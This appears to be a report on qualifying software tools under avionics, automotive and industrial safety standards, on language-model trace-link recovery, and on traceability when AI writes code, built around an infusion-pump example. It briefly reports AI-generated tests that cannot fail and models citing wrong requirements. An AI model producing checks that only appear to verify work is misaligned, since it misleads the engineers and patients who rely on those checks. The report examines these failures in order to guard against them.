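In avionics, DO-178C determines how rigorously a tool must be qualified, and a companion standard, DO-330, specifies what qualification involves. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. But the team needs assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

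The rigor depends on how the team uses the tool. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* gives the three criteria, which in paraphrase are:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team uses its output to justify dropping or reducing a different check or a development activity.
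- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it automates.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Qualification level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| TQL-1 | Criterion 1, for Level A software |
| TQL-2 | Criterion 1, for Level B software |
| TQL-3 | Criterion 1, for Level C software |
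| TQL-4 | Criterion 1 for Level D software, and criterion 2 for Levels A and B |
| TQL-5 | Criterion 2 for Levels C and D, and criterion 3 for every level |

Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at Levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and under criterion 2 the team removes one of them. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool complies with them. If the toolmaker can't supply this information, the team may qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead, but must then keep the check it had planned to remove.

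DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a tool between the company that makes it and the team that uses it. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do, then installs and tests the tool in its own working environment. It must also confirm that these requirements are complete and relevant to the check it wants to replace. A team therefore qualifies a tool for a particular use, and another team can't simply adopt the result.

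Changing a tool can reopen the question of whether its output counts as evidence. The FAA expects a company that changes a qualified tool, or the environment in which it runs, to analyze the impact. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that checks programs for errors, warns that the tool may need to be qualified again whenever a release changes its capabilities. This could lead a team to keep an old version for years, much as the cost of certification discourages manufacturers from changing their products.

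ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, uses a different method. The team first assesses the tool's impact. TI1 means that a malfunction couldn't introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI2 means that it could. For a TI2 tool, the team then judges how likely it is that someone would prevent or detect the malfunction: TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. The result is a tool confidence level:

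- TCL1 for any TI1 tool, and for a TI2 tool with TD1. The tool needs no qualification.
- TCL2 for a TI2 tool with TD2.
- TCL3 for a TI2 tool with TD3.

At TCL2 and TCL3, the team must qualify the tool, for example by testing it or by showing that it has worked well in similar use. The recommended methods depend on the automotive safety integrity level.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the program. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute to the program. For T2 and T3 tools, the team must assess how much it relies on them and how they might fail. T3 tools also need evidence that they conform to their specifications.

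### A report that misses a missing link

Suppose the pump's software has 413 requirements. Before each release, an engineer used to check by hand that every requirement had a link to a test. Now a program reports the requirements that lack one, and the engineer reads only the report.

One of the 413 requirements was added late. The safety analysts wanted the pump to stop priming automatically after 30 seconds in case a nurse forgets to stop it, and a designer labeled this requirement SW-3A to avoid renumbering the others. The program recognizes only labels that end in a digit, so it skips SW-3A and reports that no links are missing, even though nobody has written a test for that requirement. If the code for it is wrong, the motor could push air into a patient's vein.

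The program failed to reveal that a test was missing, although it didn't insert the error itself, and the engineer no longer checks for missing tests by hand. If the pump were an avionics product, criterion 3 would apply, and the team would have to qualify the program at TQL-5. The team could use the same program without qualifying it if an engineer still checked all 413 requirements by hand.

If the team also used the report to justify skipping its review of whether the tests adequately cover the requirements, Criterion 2 would apply instead, with TQL-4 at Levels A and B. Skipping that review would be a mistake even if the program worked perfectly, because a link to a test doesn't show that the test checks everything in the requirement. The DO-330 check that the tool's requirements are relevant to the team's purpose should expose the mistake.

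| Standard | Grade of the missing-link program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 at Levels A and B if the team also drops another check | It could miss an error but not insert one |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 | It could miss an error, and the level depends on the chance that something else would catch the mistake |
| IEC 61508 | T2 | It supports verification and adds nothing to the running program |

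Qualification would catch the problem with SW-3A only if the team tested a label like it. A team that had qualified the program on an earlier pump, where all the labels were numeric, could have tested it thoroughly and found no fault. Before reusing the program, the team should check how the new project differs from the earlier one.

Simple precautions help too. The program could print how many requirements it read, and the engineer would see 412 instead of 413. The team could also delete ten links from a copy of the data and check that the program reports all ten, although this wouldn't reveal the problem unless one of those links involved SW-3A or a similar label. Under ISO 26262, a team with reliable precautions might be able to claim TD1 and avoid having to qualify the program.

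Schlathölter says a version of ReqToCode for safety-critical work would need qualification. If the Traceables end up in the product, criterion 1 could apply in avionics, and the generator would then need TQL-1 for Level A software unless someone fully verified the code it generated. ImpRec doesn't need qualification if a team uses it only for extra suggestions, but a team that stops searching after reading its ten suggestions is relying on a tool that misses more than half of the relevant items.

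### Tools built on language models

A conventional program can find an empty cell in a matrix, but it can't easily detect that a tester shortened T-1 so that it no longer checks SW-2. A language model can compare the two texts and flag the mismatch, so it could help with the part of tracing that now takes the most human judgment, although it is harder to qualify than a conventional program.

In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. In EASA's view, an organization that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same principle already applies to other tools. The paper is a discussion document, not a rule, and it doesn't explain how to qualify a language model.

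International standards for using AI to design and develop safety functions are unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that covers this use among other topics. ISO/IEC 22440, a technical specification with the same title, is meant to add requirements. Its first part covers AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN.

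The ISO/IEC 22440 specification was still a draft in June 2026 and had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC reports that the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on April 11, 2026. A team that wants to use an AI tool before the specification appears will have to agree its approach with the assessor or the authority.

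### Qualifying the model

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualifying large language models under DO-330 "currently not feasible". Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells a product for managing AI output in safety-critical projects, so the company benefits if customers accept this claim. Models have improved a great deal since the paper appeared, but better performance doesn't remove the main difficulties.

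One difficulty with a language model is specifying what it does. The pump's team can explain why its conventional program skipped SW-3A, correct the rule for reading labels and test every format the project uses. The team can also write down what it wants from a language model, such as "report every requirement that its linked tests don't fully check", but it can't test every way of wording a requirement. A model that correctly handles "keep the motor stopped until a nurse acknowledges the alarm" might mishandle an equivalent sentence.

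The output can also vary when the input stays the same. A team can reduce this variation by keeping the model version and settings constant, but consistent output can still be wrong. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the team may have to requalify the tool each time.

Statistical evidence may help when there is no full specification. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, treats this as a separate kind of assurance, which requires a fixed configuration, a recurring set of similar cases and trusted correct answers for comparison. If a tool misses a fault with probability *p*, the chance that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that sees no misses in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

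To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the pump's team would need about 3,000 realistic examples of inadequate links, and the tool would have to catch them all. The pump has only 413 requirements, and most of them presumably have adequate links. A company with many similar products might collect enough examples, but it would have to show that the examples resembled the next product's requirements.

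Checking the output with a second model helps less than it might seem. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different developers. If two models agree that T-1 covers SW-2, they may have made the same mistake.

### Checking every output

A team can leave the tool unqualified if it claims no credit for the tool's output and has a person check all of it. Seres recommends recording which artifacts came from AI and whether someone has reviewed them, so that unreviewed material doesn't get mixed in with the rest.

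An engineer can check a link the model suggests, such as one from SW-3A to a test called T-9, by opening both and deciding whether the link is correct. If the model finds no problems, the engineer can verify that result only by repeating the whole search. The team can therefore use the model to find extra problems without qualifying it, but can't treat a result of no problems as a reason to stop looking.

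The reviewer must also do more than approve whatever looks reasonable. Seres describes a generated test for a temperature conversion function. The test looks normal, but it can never fail because it gets its expected answer by calling the function it is testing. Tan points out that a person's recorded approval gives an artifact authority but doesn't make it correct.

A conventional program can do some of the checking, and the team can qualify that program instead of the model. In a 2017 report for NASA on avionics research, Wagner and Cofer studied whether a team could qualify a small proof checker instead of the complex tool that produces the proofs. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter how the complex tool found the proof.

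Tan applied a similar idea to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program that generated the part's geometry. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before anyone could use it, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Later in the analysis, some calculated stresses looked favorable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so the procedure referred those results to an engineer. The study covers one workflow, carried out by the method's author, and doesn't involve trace links.

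Links are harder to check in this way than proofs or geometry. A program can confirm that SW-3A and T-9 exist and that every requirement has a link to some test. But a model that linked all 413 requirements to T-1 would pass those checks. Tan distinguishes whether a checker correctly applies its rule from whether the rule captures what people need. Here the rule is that every requirement has a link to a test, but people need the linked tests to check the requirements.

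Some links allow a better rule. To check the link from SW-3A to T-9, a program could disable the 30-second limit in a copy of the software and run T-9. If the test still passed, it wouldn't be checking the limit. If it failed, the team would have some evidence for the link that didn't depend on trusting the model. An engineer would still have to confirm that the program had disabled the right behavior and that T-9 checked for a limit of 30 seconds rather than, say, 40.

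The team could also ask a language model to write the conventional program that searches for missing links. The finished program would give the same report for the same data, and engineers could read its rules and test it on labels such as SW-3A. TQL-5 emphasizes whether a tool meets its users' needs, so the team could qualify the program much as it would one written by a person.

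## How well can software find missing links, and can people check its proposals?

Tools that keep links current are little help to a team that never recorded any. If the infusion pump's maker had kept no trace matrix and now needed one, an engineer would have 123,900 pairs to consider, given 413 requirements and 300 functions. Link recovery uses software to infer the missing links. Most methods score each pair by how likely its two artifacts are to be related, then rank the pairs. An engineer can work down the list, or the software can propose every pair that scores above a cutoff.

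### Precision, recall and F1

To test such a program, researchers run it on a project whose true links people have already worked out. They mainly report two figures:

- precision = correct proposals / all proposals
- recall = correct proposals / all true links

If a project has 20 true links and a tool proposes 16 links, of which 12 are correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

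F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.67. A tool needs both figures to be high to get a high F1.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure because true links are rare. iTrust, the medical records application that Mäder and Egyed used in their experiment, has 286 true links among 29,606 pairs of requirements and code files. A program that proposed no links would classify 99% of the pairs correctly.

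### From matching words to language models

The oldest common method, the vector-space model, compares words. It represents each artifact as a list of word counts and measures the angle between two lists with the cosine formula:

cos(r, c) = Σ rᵢcᵢ / (√Σ rᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²)

Here rᵢ and cᵢ are the number of times word *i* appears in the requirement and in the code. The result is 1 if the words appear in the same proportions in both and 0 if they share no words.

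A shortened version of SW-1 is "stop the motor when air is detected". The program drops common words and compares the rest with the names in three functions. One is a new example, `halt_drive()`, which cuts the motor's power when it receives a signal from the air monitor.

| Artifact | air | detected | motor | stop | Other words | Cosine with SW-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW-1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | |
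| `stop_on_air()` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | one, once | 6 / (√4 × √11) = 0.90 |
| `purge_line()` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | five, once each | 1 / (√4 × √6) = 0.20 |
| `halt_drive()` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | four, once each | 0 |

The method ranks `stop_on_air()` first, as it should. But it ranks `halt_drive()`, which stops the motor, below `purge_line()`, which has no requirement. Giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, as "motor" probably does in a pump's software, would lower the score of `purge_line()` but wouldn't raise that of `halt_drive()`.

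Latent semantic indexing partly solves this problem. It factorizes the table of words and artifacts and keeps only the strongest patterns of words that occur together. If "halt" and "stop" appear alongside similar words elsewhere in the project, `halt_drive()` can score above zero. Antoniol and colleagues say a 2002 paper on linking documentation to code drew many researchers to the field, in the hope of full automation.

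Researchers later trained neural networks to represent a requirement and its code as similar vectors even when they share no words. Many of these networks need known links from the same project for training, which a team without a traceability matrix doesn't have.

Large language models don't need those examples. *LiSSA* (Fuchß, Hey and colleagues, 2025) combines one with a retrieval step. A neural network turns each requirement and code file into a vector, and the program picks the 20 files closest to each requirement by cosine similarity. It then gives the language model each requirement and file as a pair, one pair at a time, and prompts it to decide whether a trace link exists.

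### Results from 2025 and 2026

LiSSA was slightly better on average than earlier methods at linking requirements to code. Its best setup, using GPT-4o, had an average F1 of 0.32 across five sets of links. The best earlier method reached 0.30, with cutoffs that the researchers had tuned to each project's correct answers. On eTour, a tourism application, LiSSA scored 0.53 and the vector-space model, also tuned, scored 0.48. Fuchß and colleagues judge LiSSA's performance insufficient for practical use, even with a person checking the results.

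The retrieval step is part of the problem, because the language model receives only the 20 retrieved files. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) found that on iTrust the correct file was among the 20 for only 152 of the 286 true links, so the model's recall could not exceed 53%.

The researchers gave GPT-5 the entire codebase with each requirement and told it that proposing a false link was better than missing a real one. In another method, one copy of the model argued for links, a second argued against them and a third decided. The table compares both methods with the researchers' own version of LiSSA, which also used GPT-5. Dronology is software for flying drones.

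| Project | Method | True links found | Missed | False proposals | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | LiSSA | 169 | 139 | 145 | 55% | 54% |
| | Whole codebase | 269 | 39 | 872 | 87% | 24% |
| | Debate | 257 | 51 | 540 | 83% | 32% |
| iTrust | LiSSA | 137 | 149 | 304 | 48% | 31% |
| | Whole codebase | 245 | 41 | 1,874 | 86% | 12% |
| | Debate | 227 | 59 | 1,286 | 79% | 15% |
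| Dronology | LiSSA | 95 | 298 | 111 | 24% | 46% |
| | Whole codebase | 274 | 119 | 1,225 | 70% | 18% |
| | Debate | 198 | 195 | 554 | 50% | 26% |

Reading the whole codebase is clearly better for finding links, but someone checking the iTrust proposals would reject nearly eight for every one they accepted.

These tests used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and newer models may do better. But a stronger model doesn't always find more links. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA, it accepted fewer links on eTour. Precision rose from 41% to 54%, while recall fell from 73% to 55%.

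*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Its system splits each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, divides the code in a similar way, and has a language model score how well the parts match. Its F1 was 0.73 on both iTrust and eTour, 0.72 on SMOS, 0.76 on eANCI and 0.71 on RETRO.NET.

These scores aren't comparable with LiSSA's, because the datasets differ, even those with the same name. R2Code's version of iTrust has 1,156 true links instead of 286. The vector-space model scored 0.59 on that version but 0.22 in LiSSA's tests, so the task seems to have been much easier. A fairer measure is R2Code's gain over the best competing method on the same data, which averaged 0.05. The iTrust results are also inconsistent, because the stated recall of 70.5% implies about 815 correct links, but the cost analysis counts all 1,156 as found.

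### Small and public test projects

None of these projects resembles a certified pump or flight computer. Dronology is the closest, since a falling drone can injure someone. iTrust holds medical records, but students built it. SMOS is a school management system.

NASA has supplied two sets of requirements from scientific instruments, which researchers use to test how well software finds links between high-level and low-level requirements. Both sets are very small, with 45 true links in CM1-NASA and 41 in MODIS, so finding or missing one link changes recall by more than two percentage points.

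The models' training data may also have included the answers. All these sets are public, and Fuchß and colleagues say they can't rule this out. If it did, the scores overstate how well the same tools would work on a company's private code.

*Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using unpublished requirements from a Japanese industrial system. It extended the text-only method from *Requirements Traceability Link Recovery via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hey, Fuchß and colleagues) to also read images, such as diagrams and screen designs. The extended method had an F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the original.

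Unfamiliar data is only one possible reason for these low scores. Another is that nearly two-thirds of the true links in the test involved an image, which the original method couldn't read. A medical device maker whose requirements include alarm flowcharts or drawings of the control panel would have the same problem.

### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (June 2026), Hey and Frattini studied whether badly written requirements are harder to trace. They labeled 28 kinds of possible defect in 189 descriptions of how people use eTour and iTrust, then ran five link-recovery methods, including LiSSA and the vector-space model. Only 16 of the 28 kinds varied enough to analyze, and 13 of those had at least a weak effect on recovery.

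Long steps, pronouns that refer to earlier text, and functionality scattered over several descriptions all made link recovery worse. Some supposed defects improved it, such as implementation details in requirements, which give a program more words to match with the code. Requirements engineers usually advise against including these details because they commit the designers too early.

Descriptions linked to many files also had better precision, by up to about 20 percentage points. This is partly because, if a program retrieves 20 files for every requirement, more of them will be correct when the requirement has 12 true links than when it has one.

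Negative statements tended to reduce both precision and recall, although this effect was less certain. Safety requirements are often negative. SW-2, for instance, could read "the motor must not restart until a nurse acknowledges the alarm". The study covers only two projects, and just one of the five methods used a language model to make the final decision, so rewriting a pump's requirements because of it would be unwise. A team using link recovery should still check its negative requirements extra carefully.

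The code itself also affects whether software finds a link. Banerjee and colleagues examined why GPT-5 missed certain links. In one eTour file, only 30 of the 281 lines concerned the requirement. Another file never mentioned the relevant concepts. Other eTour files had misleading comments that had been badly translated from Italian. According to one comment, a function returned nothing if it found a match, but it actually returned nothing if there was no match. A language model that relies on such comments may link a requirement to code that does the opposite of what is required.

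### Sixty missing links

Suppose the pump has 600 true links between requirements and functions, and a tool finds them with 90% recall and 50% precision, which is better than any result in the table above.

- The tool finds 90% of 600, or 540 true links.
- These are half of its proposals, so it proposes 1,080 links, of which 540 are false.
- It misses 60 true links.

Checking all 1,080 proposals at three minutes each would take 54 hours, half of it spent on the 540 false links. But the engineer sees every false link and has a chance to reject it, while nothing on the list points to the 60 missing ones.

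The links that the tool missed are also hard to find by other means. They make up about one in 2,000 of the 122,820 pairs that it didn't propose, so an engineer who checked 1,000 of those pairs at random would have only about a 39% chance of finding at least one.

A simple program could list any requirement that has no links at all. It is worse if the tool misses only some of a requirement's links, because the requirement then looks traced. Suppose the tool correctly links SW-2 to `stop_on_air()` but misses `ack_alarm()`, the function that records a nurse's acknowledgment. If a programmer later changed `ack_alarm()` so that alarms clear themselves after a minute, the pump could restart by itself, and nothing in the matrix would show that the change affects SW-2.

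The missing tenth of the links probably isn't random, because tools tend to miss links where the words differ, where the relevant code is a small part of a large file, or where it is spread across several files. Engineers searching by keyword are likely to miss many of the same links.

F1 does not show how much this matters. A second tool with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% would have the same F1 as the first, 0.64. It would make only 33 false proposals, but it would miss 300 links. For this reason, many researchers also report F2, which gives more weight to recall. The first tool's F2 is 0.78 and the second's is 0.55.

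False links can be dangerous too if someone accepts them. If the tool links SW-2 to a test that only mentions the alarm and an engineer approves the link, the matrix will show SW-2 as tested when it may not be. If someone accepts a link between `purge_line()` and the requirement about priming, the function will no longer show up as code without a requirement. So wrongly accepted links do most harm when a team is looking for gaps, and missed links when it is working out what a change affects.

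### People who check the proposals

The usual way to deal with these errors is to have an engineer check the tool's work. Researchers in California and Kentucky tested how well people do this. *Automated Requirements Traceability*, Cuddeback's (2010) master's thesis, describes their first experiment, which had 26 participants.

*On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, gives the fullest results, combining several rounds with 84 students in all. Each student received a set of proposed links between 32 requirements and 17 tests for a small program that formats Java code. The researchers chose the precision and recall of each set in advance. The students had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones. Some used a tracing tool and others worked on paper.

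The table gives the average results, with the starting values worked out from the reported changes.

| Starting set | Students | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% |

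Students who started with a poor set of links improved it greatly, partly because it left more room for improvement, while those who started with a good set generally made it worse. Final recall, the share of true links that students included, didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the good sets had started with most of the true links.

The second row is the most relevant to current tools, since methods that read the whole codebase also produce high recall and low precision. These students removed many false links but also removed true ones. If the pump's engineers changed the precision and recall of their 1,080 proposals by as many percentage points as the students did, they would have about 668 links, of which 194 would be false. The number of missing links would rise from 60 to 126.

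Fourteen students said they had checked all or nearly all the links they were given, and their recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Most of them had started with high recall, so it had further to fall, but the effect remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the starting sets. People who expect to find mistakes may begin to see them in correct links.

None of the 84 students recovered the exact set of true links, although together they found every true link. Several people could therefore work separately and then discuss every link that any of them would keep. This would take longer and bring in more false links, but it should lose fewer true ones.

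The experiment is a weak guide to professional work. It used one program with 23 true links, and the participants were students whose extra credit didn't depend on how well they did. Prior experience made no significant difference, but few participants can have had much. An engineer who has worked on the pump for five years would know things about `halt_drive()` that a student couldn't guess from a listing. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a human check will correct the tool's errors. In 2017, in the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, researchers described a plan to repeat the experiment.

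### Explanations and automatic checkers

Researchers studying language models have reported more about how many links people would have to check than about how well people would check them. Banerjee and colleagues counted the proposed links and assumed that each takes the same effort to review, but they did not have engineers review them.

Current tools can also give a reason for each proposal. A good reason could stop an engineer from rejecting a true link between items that use different words, such as the one from SW-1 to `halt_drive()`. But a fluent reason may persuade people to accept a false link they would otherwise have rejected. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same proposals, one with the reasons and one without.

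A second model could also do the checking. Banerjee and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5 look for false links among the proposals and another revise the list. On Dronology, false proposals fell from 1,225 to 478, but true links found also fell, from 274 to 192. The system also removed many false links and lost some true ones on eTour and iTrust. The students did much the same when they started with similar sets of proposals.

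In R2Code, the model checks each link by writing an explanation for it and scoring whether the explanation is consistent with the requirement. This step doesn't compare the explanation with the code. If the model wrote that `purge_line()` "stops the motor when air is detected", the explanation would agree with SW-1 but still be false.

Huang and colleagues had the model output a confidence level for each link so that a team could set its own cutoff. A higher cutoff removed false links but also some true ones. A team can therefore use a low cutoff when analyzing a change, to miss fewer links, and a higher one when time is short, to get fewer false links. Even a low cutoff can't recover a link that the tool never proposed.

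Checking a given link may be easier than searching for an unknown one. According to *ReqToCode*, the method in *TVR* validated links between automotive requirements with 98.87% accuracy on industrial data. A pump maker that already has a matrix could use such a method to find doubtful links. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many missing links the method would find.

### Evidence of a process, or a description made afterwards?

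Suppose the tool proposes a link from SW-1 to `halt_drive()`, and an engineer reads both and confirms the link. As direct evidence about the pump, it is about as good as a link a programmer recorded on the day the function was written.

Recovered links are much weaker as indirect evidence that the team worked carefully. *ReqToCode* points out that all recovery methods, from the earliest word-matching to language models, work retrospectively. Recovered links therefore have the same weakness as a matrix assembled just before submission, and a good tool makes such a matrix much easier for a careless team to produce.

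Recovered links are especially poor evidence that all code has a purpose. If a programmer wrote `purge_line()` without a requirement, a search for the most similar requirement will still return one. The link would then give the function a justification that nobody had when it was written. An engineer reviewing the link should check whether the requirement calls for the function and, if it doesn't, send the function to the safety analysts.

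Some reasons for links can't be recovered from the artifacts. For example, H-1 is linked to a requirement about battery voltage, but the two texts have almost nothing in common, and the reason for the link may be recorded only in the memory of the engineer who found that the sensor misses bubbles when the battery is low. Participants at the 2017 meeting saw an advantage in having one or two members of the project team do after-the-fact tracing, instead of whoever happened to be available.

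A team that uses recovered links should therefore mark them as recovered and record the date, the tool and the name of the person who confirmed each one. A reviewer could then use the links to find the relevant code without treating them as evidence of how the team had worked. Presenting them as records made during development would be misleading, even if every link were correct.

Link recovery is probably most useful to a team that already has a traceability matrix. The team can run the tool, compare its proposals with the recorded links and look into the differences. A proposed link that nobody recorded may point to a gap in the matrix, and a recorded link that the tool doesn't propose may be out of date. The team can also roughly test the tool by counting how many of the recorded links it finds. If the team treats the proposals only as extra suggestions, it doesn't need to qualify the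 tool, and a link the tool misses leaves the team no worse off.

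## What happens to traceability when AI writes the code?

A language model that writes a function can, at the same time, write the trace link between that function and its requirement. The infusion pump's maker could have a full trace matrix on the day it finished the code, with no links to reconstruct later. People disagree about what such a matrix would be worth as evidence.

Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* cites a survey of 785 developers in which 89% of embedded software teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of organizations prohibited the assistants, but developers in most of those organizations reported using them anyway.

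### The case that AI breaks the chain

Jama Software argues that when a model implements a feature, it makes dozens of unstated decisions about details such as timeouts, error handling and input limits. In avionics, many of these would be derived requirements, which the team has to justify and send to the safety analysts. The decisions go unrecorded unless the team's process captures them.

Suppose the pump's team asks a model to write `stop_on_air()` from SW-1, the requirement to stop the motor within half a second of an air signal. The generated code ignores the sensor for two seconds after power-up, a common way to avoid false readings while a sensor settles. If a nurse changes the battery during an infusion and a bubble is at the sensor when the pump restarts, the motor pushes the bubble past the sensor. The model may have put "SW-1" in a comment beside the delay, in which case the matrix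 links the delay to that requirement.

A reviewer could ask a human programmer why the delay is there, although programmers forget their reasons or change jobs. A team can also ask an AI model, so Panda (2026) goes too far in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* by writing that nobody can ask an AI agent to explain its decisions afterwards. But the model's answer is new text written in reply to the question, and may have little to do with how the delay got there.

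According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), code with no requirement is a certification finding under DO-178C, so it is a problem for the applicant even if it is harmless and works correctly.

Jama Software accepts AI-written code but wants teams to give the model approved requirements from a database, which is the kind of product Jama sells. Its slogan is that the model can write the code but "cannot write the safety case". A model could draft a safety case, but the pump's maker would still be responsible for it.

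### The case that authorship doesn't matter

The opposing view is that it makes no difference who or what wrote the code, because standards set rules for artifacts and for the checks on them. *ReqToCode* points out that a compiler checks a reference to a requirement in the same way in AI-written and handwritten code. The team can also put the code element that represents SW-1 into the prompt, so that the model has something definite to refer to. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes its proof tools as "agnostic to the origin of the code". In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes that he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code that people have reviewed.

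AI could also remove the main reason for gaps, which is the time it takes to create links. Linking the pump's 413 requirements to individual functions would take about 310 hours at the 45 minutes per requirement that Heindl and Biffl measured. A model could do most of that work as it wrote the code.

This view is largely right about the rules, since DO-178C has the same objectives for source code whether a person or an AI writes it. But trace links that take little effort to produce are weaker evidence that the team was careful, because a careless team could produce them just as easily. The links could still help an engineer find the code that a change affects, if they are correct.

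### Asking a model to cite its requirements

Panda's June 2026 study is a rare controlled test of trace links in AI-written code. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5-turbo, wrote Python programs for 20 and 50 tasks respectively. Each task had four versions of the instructions, and each model completed every version three times in separate sessions, which gave 840 programs in total. In one version, the model had to put a requirement identifier beside every non-trivial line.

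Panda then planted extra functions, unauthorized imports and needless optimizations in some of the programs. The planted lines cited requirements that didn't exist, and the altered programs still passed all their functional tests. A simple check listed every identifier in the code and flagged any that wasn't in the specification.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Planted code that the check caught | 86.4% | 88.0% |
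| Unaltered programs checked | 60 | 150 |
| Unaltered programs citing a nonexistent requirement | 0 | 0 |

In the Claude study, the check missed about 12% of the planted code. Panda attributes these misses to lines that carried no citation. A second check for uncited lines should catch them. The other three versions of the instructions scored 0%, but only because the code written under them had no citations to check.

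The last row of the table is the most encouraging, with no invented identifiers in 210 programs. If the programs were independent, this result would put the true rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. They weren't fully independent, because each task supplied three of them.

However, the check only tests whether the cited requirement exists. If a model wrote `purge_line()`, the pump function that runs the motor at full speed, and cited SW-1 beside it, the check would find SW-1 in the specification and pass the line. The two-second delay would pass too. A model given the list of requirements rarely needs to invent an identifier, so citing a real but wrong requirement is probably the more common error. The study didn't measure how often that happens.

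Requiring citations also made the code vary more between sessions. Panda compared programs written for the same task in different sessions, ignoring comments. When citations were required, average similarity fell from 0.75 to 0.54 for Claude and from 0.64 to 0.51 for GLM. For GLM, the effect was clear only on tasks that were small or not too difficult. A team that requires citations and regenerates a small function after every change might therefore have more new code to review each time.

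### When one model writes the code, the tests and the links

Suppose a model misreads SW-2 and lets the motor restart as soon as the bubble has passed, without waiting for a nurse to acknowledge the alarm. If the same model then writes the test, the test may expect the same behavior. The code then passes, and the matrix links both code and test to SW-2, so all three artifacts are consistent with each other but not with the requirement.

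*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. The study collected faulty programs that the models had written, then had each model write tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to build three small services, and planted 46 faults in correct versions of them.

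| Study | Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Same model, after writing the faulty code | 14% |
| | Same model, from the task description alone | 25% |
| Sion and April | The model that built the service | 85% |
| | Same model in a new session | 95% |
| | Another company's model in a new session | 85% |

The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to detect and used smaller models. But in both studies, tests were better when their author hadn't just written the code.

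In Sion and April's study, the builder's code was right every time, but its tests left out some of the code's behavior, so a later edit could have broken that behavior without anyone noticing. The new session read the specification before the code. It also questioned points that the researchers had deliberately left vague, which the builder never did. For the pump, a model that reads SW-2 before any code might ask whether a nurse can acknowledge the alarm while air is still at the sensor.

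Extra checking can reject correct programs. Even after the researchers fixed a defect in their own test software, the new session's tests would have blocked the release of a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

The evidence is mixed on whether using a different company's model gives more independence. Sion and April found no benefit, but they tried only one alternative, which may have been worse at the task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. About 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain, and 72% did so on unusual inputs such as extreme values. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five came from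 one model.

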